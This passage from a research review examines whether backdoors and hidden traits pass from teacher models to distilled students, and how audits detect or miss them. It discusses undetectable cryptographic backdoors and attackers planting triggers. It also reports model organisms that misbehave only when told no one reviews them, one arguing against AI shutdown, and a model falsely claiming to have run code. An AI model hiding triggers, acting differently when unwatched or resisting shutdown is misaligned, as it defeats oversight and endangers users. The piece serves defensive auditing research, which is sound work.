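If a teacher has a backdoor of the kind in Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem, a developer without the key who distils the teacher on ordinary prompts is unlikely to pass the backdoor on. Running those prompts through the teacher is an efficient procedure, so by the theorem it has almost no chance of finding an input where the teacher differs from its clean original. The student's training data is therefore almost certainly the same as a placebo student's. The backdoor stays out of the data for the same reason that tests miss it. For logit distillation, this holds only if the backdoor leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged as well as its final answers. The French backdoor was less well hidden. It slightly changed how the teacher wrote numbers, which let it pass through number sequences.

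An attacker with the key could get around this by planting triggered prompts in the developer's collection. The student would then train on examples of the backdoor's behaviour, but Kaneko's argument implies that it couldn't learn the rule from them if the rule is hard enough. It might instead memorise the examples or learn a cruder rule, which an auditor would be more likely to find by chance. The refusal students, for example, often reacted to wrong strings in the trigger's usual place.

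If the teacher learned its backdoor from poisoned data, the limit also applies to the student. Kaneko extends the proof to any dataset that can be computed efficiently from the labelled examples, such as the preference data used to train a chatbot. A poisoned teacher's answers seem to qualify, since one can compute them by training the teacher on the examples and then running it. The extension doesn't cover a teacher whose weights someone edited directly, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 when they built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The argument about ordinary prompts still applies to such a teacher if its backdoor is as well hidden as the theorem requires.

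Traits that arise by accident are even further from what the proofs require, because nobody chose a secret key for them. Examples are the student whose preference for wolves depended on the name "Qwen" and the model that gave misaligned answers about fishing trips. Training linked those traits to features of the data, and someone with the data could look for those features.

An inherited trigger can still be hard to find. A student could learn a long random password from a small share of its training prompts, much as the refusal students learned their meaningless string. An auditor would have a clue if the student also reacted to similar strings, but no theorem guarantees that it would.

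The cryptographic results also apply in full to a student made by someone else. Its maker could have distilled it honestly and then added an undetectable backdoor, or started from a base model that already had one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that most natural versions of their first backdoor survive further training by gradient descent, so distillation might not remove it. A placebo student trained from the same base model would have the backdoor too, so comparing the two students would reveal no difference.

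## What can evidence from outside the student's behaviour add?

A developer who distilled a student can examine its weights, its training data, the teacher and the base model as well as its answers, and can train other students for comparison. Researchers have built tests that use each of these, and several find traits that ordinary questioning would miss. But most are designed to find a trait that is always present, such as a fondness for owls, and few can find one that appears only in response to a trigger the testers haven't tried.

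### Comparison with placebo students

Madl tested what an auditor can learn from the finished student and a set of placebo students, without the teacher or the trait's name. The simplest traits were preferences for a single token, such as "seven" or "owl". The students acquired these preferences from the teacher's probabilities even though Madl had removed the favoured token from the training calculation.

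The auditor gives each student neutral prompts and finds which token in the vocabulary has risen most in probability compared with the placebo students. With 50,000 tokens, some token always rises by chance, so the auditor also records the largest rise in each placebo student and flags a student only if its largest rise is greater than nearly all of those.

The scan distinguished students with the trait from placebo students almost perfectly. Madl measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen student with the trait looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen placebo student, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The scan scored 0.999 for Pythia models and 0.996 for Qwen3.5, even counting students whose probability for the favoured token was only about 0.03%. In a run with 30 placebo students, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 6.7%. The scan usually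 identified the trait too. The favoured token was among the five most suspicious in all 32 students of each family, and in 80% of cases in a larger set.

The scan does so well because the trait is a raised probability of "seven". Anyone who reads all the finished model's probabilities can see it, even though "seven" was left out of the training calculation.

Conditional sycophancy was much harder to identify. When Madl ran the scan on a small Gemma student that had inherited it, the student looked abnormal, but no single token accounted for the behaviour. Madl then edited the output layer to suppress the most suspicious tokens, but the student agreed with false claims as much as before. An auditor would know that this student differed from the placebo students but not how. Outside an experiment, that is weak evidence, because a real teacher differs from any placebo teacher in many harmless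 ways that could also make its student look abnormal.

Madl then tried two more active screens, after deciding what would count as failure. One checked whether a behaviour weakened sharply when the student stored its weights in a coarser 16-bit format during training. Single-token preferences mostly fail to form in that format, so sharp weakening might mean the behaviour was inherited. The sycophantic student's agreement with false claims barely changed. The change in four placebo students was about three to five times as large and in the opposite direction, so the screen could not identify the sycophantic student.

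The other screen looked for a backdoor. The teacher refused requests marked as restricted unless they contained a secret trigger, and its student inherited this rule from training prompts that included the trigger. Madl tried to make the student comply without the trigger by using gradient descent to adjust a soft prompt, a list of numbers that takes the place of words in the input. This search should succeed sooner if the model already has a hidden way of complying. But on Gemma, the backdoored student's compliance score early in the search was 0.31, compared with an average of 0.78 for five placebo students, so an auditor relying on this screen would have judged it safer than the clean models. On Qwen3.5, the backdoored student's score fell within the range of the placebo students.

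These experiments are small. The two models Madl used for the full set of audits have about a billion parameters each, the sycophancy tests used about 20 facts, and the soft-prompt screen compared one backdoored student with five placebo students in each family. Madl did not search for the trigger itself, probe the model's internal activity or fine-tune the student to bring out the behaviour. The results show that these particular screens fail, but Madl doesn't claim they prove that such traits are undetectable.

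### Finding a preference in the weights or the data

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* searches the weights directly. LoRA stores the weights added in training separately from the original weights, so an auditor with both can examine the addition alone. For each of 12,688 English words, the paper's "weight lens" finds the direction of internal activity that represents the word in the base model, then measures how strongly the added weights push activity along that direction. The highest-scoring word is the predicted trait.

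The researchers tried this on 30 students trained on number sequences from teachers that favoured one animal or colour. The right word came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all of them. When another word came first, it was close in meaning, such as "kitten" for students whose teachers favoured cats. By comparing the scores with those of ten placebo students, the researchers could separate students with a trait from those without one almost perfectly.

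The lens doesn't run the student, so it doesn't depend on using the right system prompt. It might find a preference like that of the wolf students, which a tester with the wrong prompt would miss. But it can only find a trait that corresponds to a word or short phrase. For 19 students whose teachers were prompted to hate an animal or colour, the top words were negative ones such as "coward", and the animal or colour was never in the top ten. A modified version, which removes the top word and looks again, found the animal or colour for ten of the 19. A backdoor is harder still to find, because no word in a dictionary expresses a rule connecting two things, such as "refuse when this string appears". The experiments cover only simple concepts that a system prompt gave to the teacher.

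Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the trait in the training data instead. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, on average no other prompt makes the teacher's answers as probable. An auditor can therefore search for the prompt that makes the data most probable. Their method, SALVE, fits a soft prompt to the data, then has the model describe it in words. SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best predict the data.

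SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number sequences produced by teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the animal. The best earlier method named it in 7 of 20, and most earlier methods never did. SALVE also found the trait in data from which students had not picked it up, so it measures what a dataset could teach rather than what a given student learned. That is still useful to know before training, because Hu and colleagues got some of those students to inherit the trait by making modest changes to the training method.

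In principle, SALVE could recover a conditional instruction, such as "answer in French if the user has a woman's name". The number experiments don't test this, and the signal would be much weaker because a teacher with a backdoor writes almost normally when the trigger is absent.

### How STIFLE finds a shared direction

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents STIFLE, a method that compares several students of one teacher and does not require the trait to correspond to a word. A constant trait affects everything the teacher writes, so it should change every student in much the same way. What each student learns about mathematics or summarising depends on its training task.

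The developer has the teacher write answers for m different tasks and trains a fresh copy of the base model on each set. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of student j gives a list of changes, Δⱼ. STIFLE averages these lists to get Δ̄ and computes a matrix S, which records how much the students differ from the average in each direction. Its estimate of the trait's direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ ÷ ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

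Applying S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the students disagree. Here are invented figures for four students and two directions, one for the trait and one for a useful skill:

| Student's training task | Movement towards the trait | Movement towards the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 0.9 | 2 |
| Code | 0.9 | 6 |
| Lists of names | 1.1 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 1.1 | 6 |
| Average | 1.0 | 4 |
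| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Average ÷ variance | 100 | 1 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill, by 4 to 1. Dividing by the variance gives an estimate that points almost entirely towards the trait, by 100 to 1. We can divide each column separately here because the two movements are uncorrelated across the students. With real weights, the matrix S accounts for correlations.

The paper proves that the share of û pointing away from the trait is at most about (ρ₁/ρ₂)², where ρ is the variance divided by the square of the average, ρ₁ is its value for the trait, and ρ₂ is its value for the most consistent skill. In the example, ρ₁ is 0.01 and ρ₂ is 0.25, so the limit is about 0.16%. The proof assumes that the trait moves every student in the same direction, that the tasks don't require it, and that the tasks differ enough for their individual effects to cancel.

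The researchers tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks. Three came from the original work on subliminal learning, and seven were new, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. A system prompt told each teacher to love an animal. For each task, they computed û from the students of the other nine tasks, then subtracted some or all of the component along û from the tenth student's changes. This could remove the animal preference with little effect on the student's performance on its task.

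To find out what an unknown direction represents, the developer makes a much larger change along it and reads what the student writes. When the team subtracted the component five to eight times, students mentioned their teacher's animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. At higher multiples, they wrote gibberish. Subtracting the component several times changes the student in the opposite direction from its training, so it is a little surprising that students still mention the animal. The size of the change may matter more than its sign, much as students of owl-loving teachers also named owls as their least favourite animal.

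STIFLE always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait, and the paper warns that the result needs interpreting. But if large changes along the direction reveal nothing, the paper concludes that no trait meeting its assumptions passed to the students. This result would be valuable because it would cover traits nobody had named. It would still depend on a person recognising the trait in the altered student's text, which is easier for a trait involving butterflies than for a subtle political slant. The method also requires a teacher that can write several datasets, so somebody with only a finished student can't use it.

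### Are unevenly transferred traits harmless?

STIFLE misses a trait that affects some students far more than others. The paper calls this failure "largely benign", on the grounds that a trait which transfers erratically won't show up in enough situations to be dangerous.

For constant traits, this is mostly right. In the news-summary task, a love of whales passed to the student almost completely, and a love of giraffes did not pass at all. Failing to detect the love of giraffes does no harm, because that student doesn't have it.

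The argument fails for conditional traits, because one student can inherit the trait in full even when transfer is uneven across students. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, student models almost never showed the refusal backdoor unless a few of their training prompts contained the trigger. Suppose a developer trains ten students for STIFLE and only one set of prompts contains the trigger. If that student moves 10 units towards the backdoor and the others don't move, the average is 1 and the variance is 9. The average divided by the variance is then 0.11, lower than the skill's score of 1 in the table. STIFLE would therefore suppress the backdoor more strongly than an ordinary skill, although one of the ten students has the full backdoor.

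A trait that shows in few contexts can still be a serious threat, though the paper treats it as a small one. A student that deletes a customer's files in one task out of 100,000 would do so ten times a day if it handled a million tasks a day, whereas one that names owls in half of its answers harms nobody. With a backdoor, anyone who knows the trigger can decide how often the behaviour appears.

However, a conditional trait could leave a trace spread evenly through everything the teacher writes. The teacher with the French backdoor wrote numbers slightly differently even though no name appeared in them, and its other output might contain similar traces. If so, STIFLE might find the direction, and a large change along it might make a student write French without the trigger. The paper does not report testing this.

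### Fine-tuning without the trigger

Fine-tuning can test for a conditional trait more directly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour they suspect and measure how readily it learns the behaviour. A model that already behaves this way under some trigger should need less training to do it everywhere than a model that has to learn it from scratch. The examples don't include the trigger, so the auditor doesn't have to know it.

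Unrestricted training would teach the behaviour to nearly any model. The team therefore updates only a random fraction of the trainable weights. If the fraction is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, they all learn. Somewhere between, usually at 3% to 25%, a model with the hidden behaviour pulls ahead. The main measure is

R = score after training a fraction of the weights ÷ score after training all of them,

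where another AI model scores how strongly the answers show the behaviour.

For the main test, the team trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One failed to mention obvious dangers, for example, and another argued against shutting down AI systems. Each had a control model that behaved well under the same prompts. The team first tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal their behaviour through text alone, such as writing the start of an admission for them to finish. The misbehaving models revealed it no more often than the controls.

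The team then trained all ten models on 450 examples, updating 5% of the weights. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour came to show it more strongly than its control did. When the team trained each misbehaving model on all five sets of examples, four recovered nearly all of their own behaviour but not the other behaviours. The exception was laziness (stopping partway through a long list), which every model was slow to learn.

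Seven models from AuditBench provided a harder test because the examples did not exactly match the planted behaviour. For the model that criticises AI laws, for instance, the examples dismissed a company's internal safety checks. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did, most clearly when the team updated 10% to 20% of the weights. Tolerance for inexact examples would help with distilled students, which often inherit a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one. But the team had screened 13 models and dropped six, including the one that favours Russia's interests, because they didn't show their behaviour clearly under the right prompts. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method works on faint traits.

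Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B falsely claim to have run code. Roughly a million attempts had found no prompt that made it lash out at a user, and about 920,000 had found none that made it recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights updated, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Lashing out appeared when 10% of the weights were updated, and drug recommendations appeared at 15%.

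The match with the search is encouraging, but it may have arisen because developers train models hard against cruelty and drug advice. That could make these slower to learn than a false claim about code, whatever the model's hidden tendencies. The experiment had no control model to rule this out. A comparison across models gives better evidence. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after repeated failures, and it needed fewer updated weights to learn to express distress from single puzzles than two models without that tendency did. Its distress was not completely hidden, though, since it already scored 15 out of 100 before the training.

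Kane and colleagues state that they have not established the method's false positive and false negative rates. The best fraction of weights, which they found by trying a range, also varied from 3–10% for most of the planted behaviours to 10–50% for laziness. An auditor with one suspect model needs a rule for deciding from its learning curve whether it inherited a trait, and no such rule exists yet. A set of placebo students could provide one by showing how much the curve varies among students that inherited nothing.

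None of the students in the experiments had inherited a trait through distillation, and an inherited trait may be too weak to speed up learning. To use the method, the developer must also name each suspicion and have a set of examples for it. When the method succeeds, the developer learns that a trigger probably exists but not what it is.

Fine-tuning succeeded where Madl's soft prompt failed, though the two were tested on different models and traits. Both methods try to bring out a hidden behaviour without its trigger, but a soft prompt changes only the input, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. Applying both to the same backdoored students would show whether that difference matters.

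### Evidence from the student's origin

Before testing a student, a developer can also estimate how likely it is to have inherited a trait. This prior probability depends on whether the teacher is likely to have the trait, which the developer can assess by examining the teacher, and on whether distillation is likely to pass it on, which depends on the choice of base model and training data.

When a student trains on sampled text, it is usually less likely to inherit its teacher's traits if the two have different base models. But in experiments by Tang and colleagues, some students with a different base model still picked up a preference from sampled text, and a shared base model gave no consistent advantage under on-policy logit distillation. Hu and colleagues cite work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits crossed between models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.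 Habits that show in ordinary text, such as political censorship, can also cross between model families through ordinary learning.

Madl adds an exception with a clear mechanism. A language model's output layer holds a list of numbers for each token, and related words have similar lists. A teacher that favours "seven" therefore also gives slightly more probability to "eight" and "nine". A student that copies those two probabilities also raises its probability of "seven", even when "seven" is left out of the training calculation. Separately trained models learn similar relationships between words, so the preference can pass between them. It passed from a Pythia teacher to RedPajama-3B, which has different pretraining data but the same vocabulary, about as strongly as to a student that shared the teacher's base model. The favoured token's average probability was 0.58 in RedPajama-3B and 0.53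 in the student with the shared base model.

Using sequence distillation instead of logit distillation also lowers the risk, most clearly for conditional traits such as the refusal backdoors studied by Mansurov and colleagues. The protection weakens as the dataset grows, since the French backdoor eventually transferred through sampled text.

Single-token preferences are again an exception. When Madl's students trained on random text and were given only the teacher's most likely token at each position, without probabilities, the favoured token's probability still reached 0.51, compared with 0.55 under logit distillation. In a more realistic version, where students trained on number sequences written by the teacher, the probability of the favoured digit reached only 0.017. That is about 110 times its starting probability, but few users would notice it.

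Calculating the risk for a particular teacher and dataset would be better. Madl tried to do this using coverage, the cosine of the angle between the student's first training update and the direction the teacher moved in when it learned the trait. In small networks that recognise digits, coverage predicted almost perfectly which students would inherit the teacher's skill. It was less reliable in language models. It ranked single-token preferences well in one Pythia model (an AUROC of 0.94) but no better than chance in Qwen. Changing the base model lowered coverage without lowering transfer, and coverage predicted conditional sycophancy only weakly. No formula therefore replaces experiments on similar teachers and students.

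Even a rough estimate of how likely the student is to have inherited a trait can matter more than a test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a teacher has a narrow backdoor (all the figures here are invented). If logit distillation into the same base model passes it on half the time, the student has a 5% chance of having it. If sequence distillation into a different base model passes it on 2% of the time, the chance is 0.2%. By comparison, a behavioural audit that detects such backdoors 10% of the time would, if it found nothing, lower the 5% only to about 4.5%. The weakness of this reasoning is that the 2% has to come from experiments on a few traits in small models.

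Examining the teacher can lower the estimated chance that it has a hidden trait. If that chance is 40%, and a teacher with the trait has a 50% chance of passing it on, the student's risk is 20%. If an audit with 60% sensitivity and no false alarms then finds no trait in the teacher, the 40% falls to about 21% and the student's risk to about 10.5%.

The teacher is often easier to test than the student because its trait is usually stronger and it may respond to a wider range of inputs. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, the Gemma teachers reacted to a misplaced trigger far more often than their students did, so a tester who got the trigger slightly wrong would have been much more likely to detect the trait in the teacher. But questioning can work better on the student. Students of the AuditBench models described the planted behaviour more readily than their teachers did. A developer with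 access to both models should therefore test the teacher as well as the student.

An audit of the teacher misses a narrow trigger for the same reason an audit of the student does, and repeating the same questions on the student adds little. Records of how the teacher was made are more useful. A list of its training sources and system prompts gives the auditor candidate triggers, and a trustworthy maker reduces the chance of a planted one. Madl recommends controlling the teacher and the distillation process for traits of this kind because tests on finished students failed, but did not measure how well such control works.

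Evidence about a student's origin is also only as reliable as the records behind it. A developer who ran the distillation knows which base model, prompts and probabilities were used to make the student, but a company that downloads the finished model has only the supplier's description. Even an accurate description of the distillation wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.
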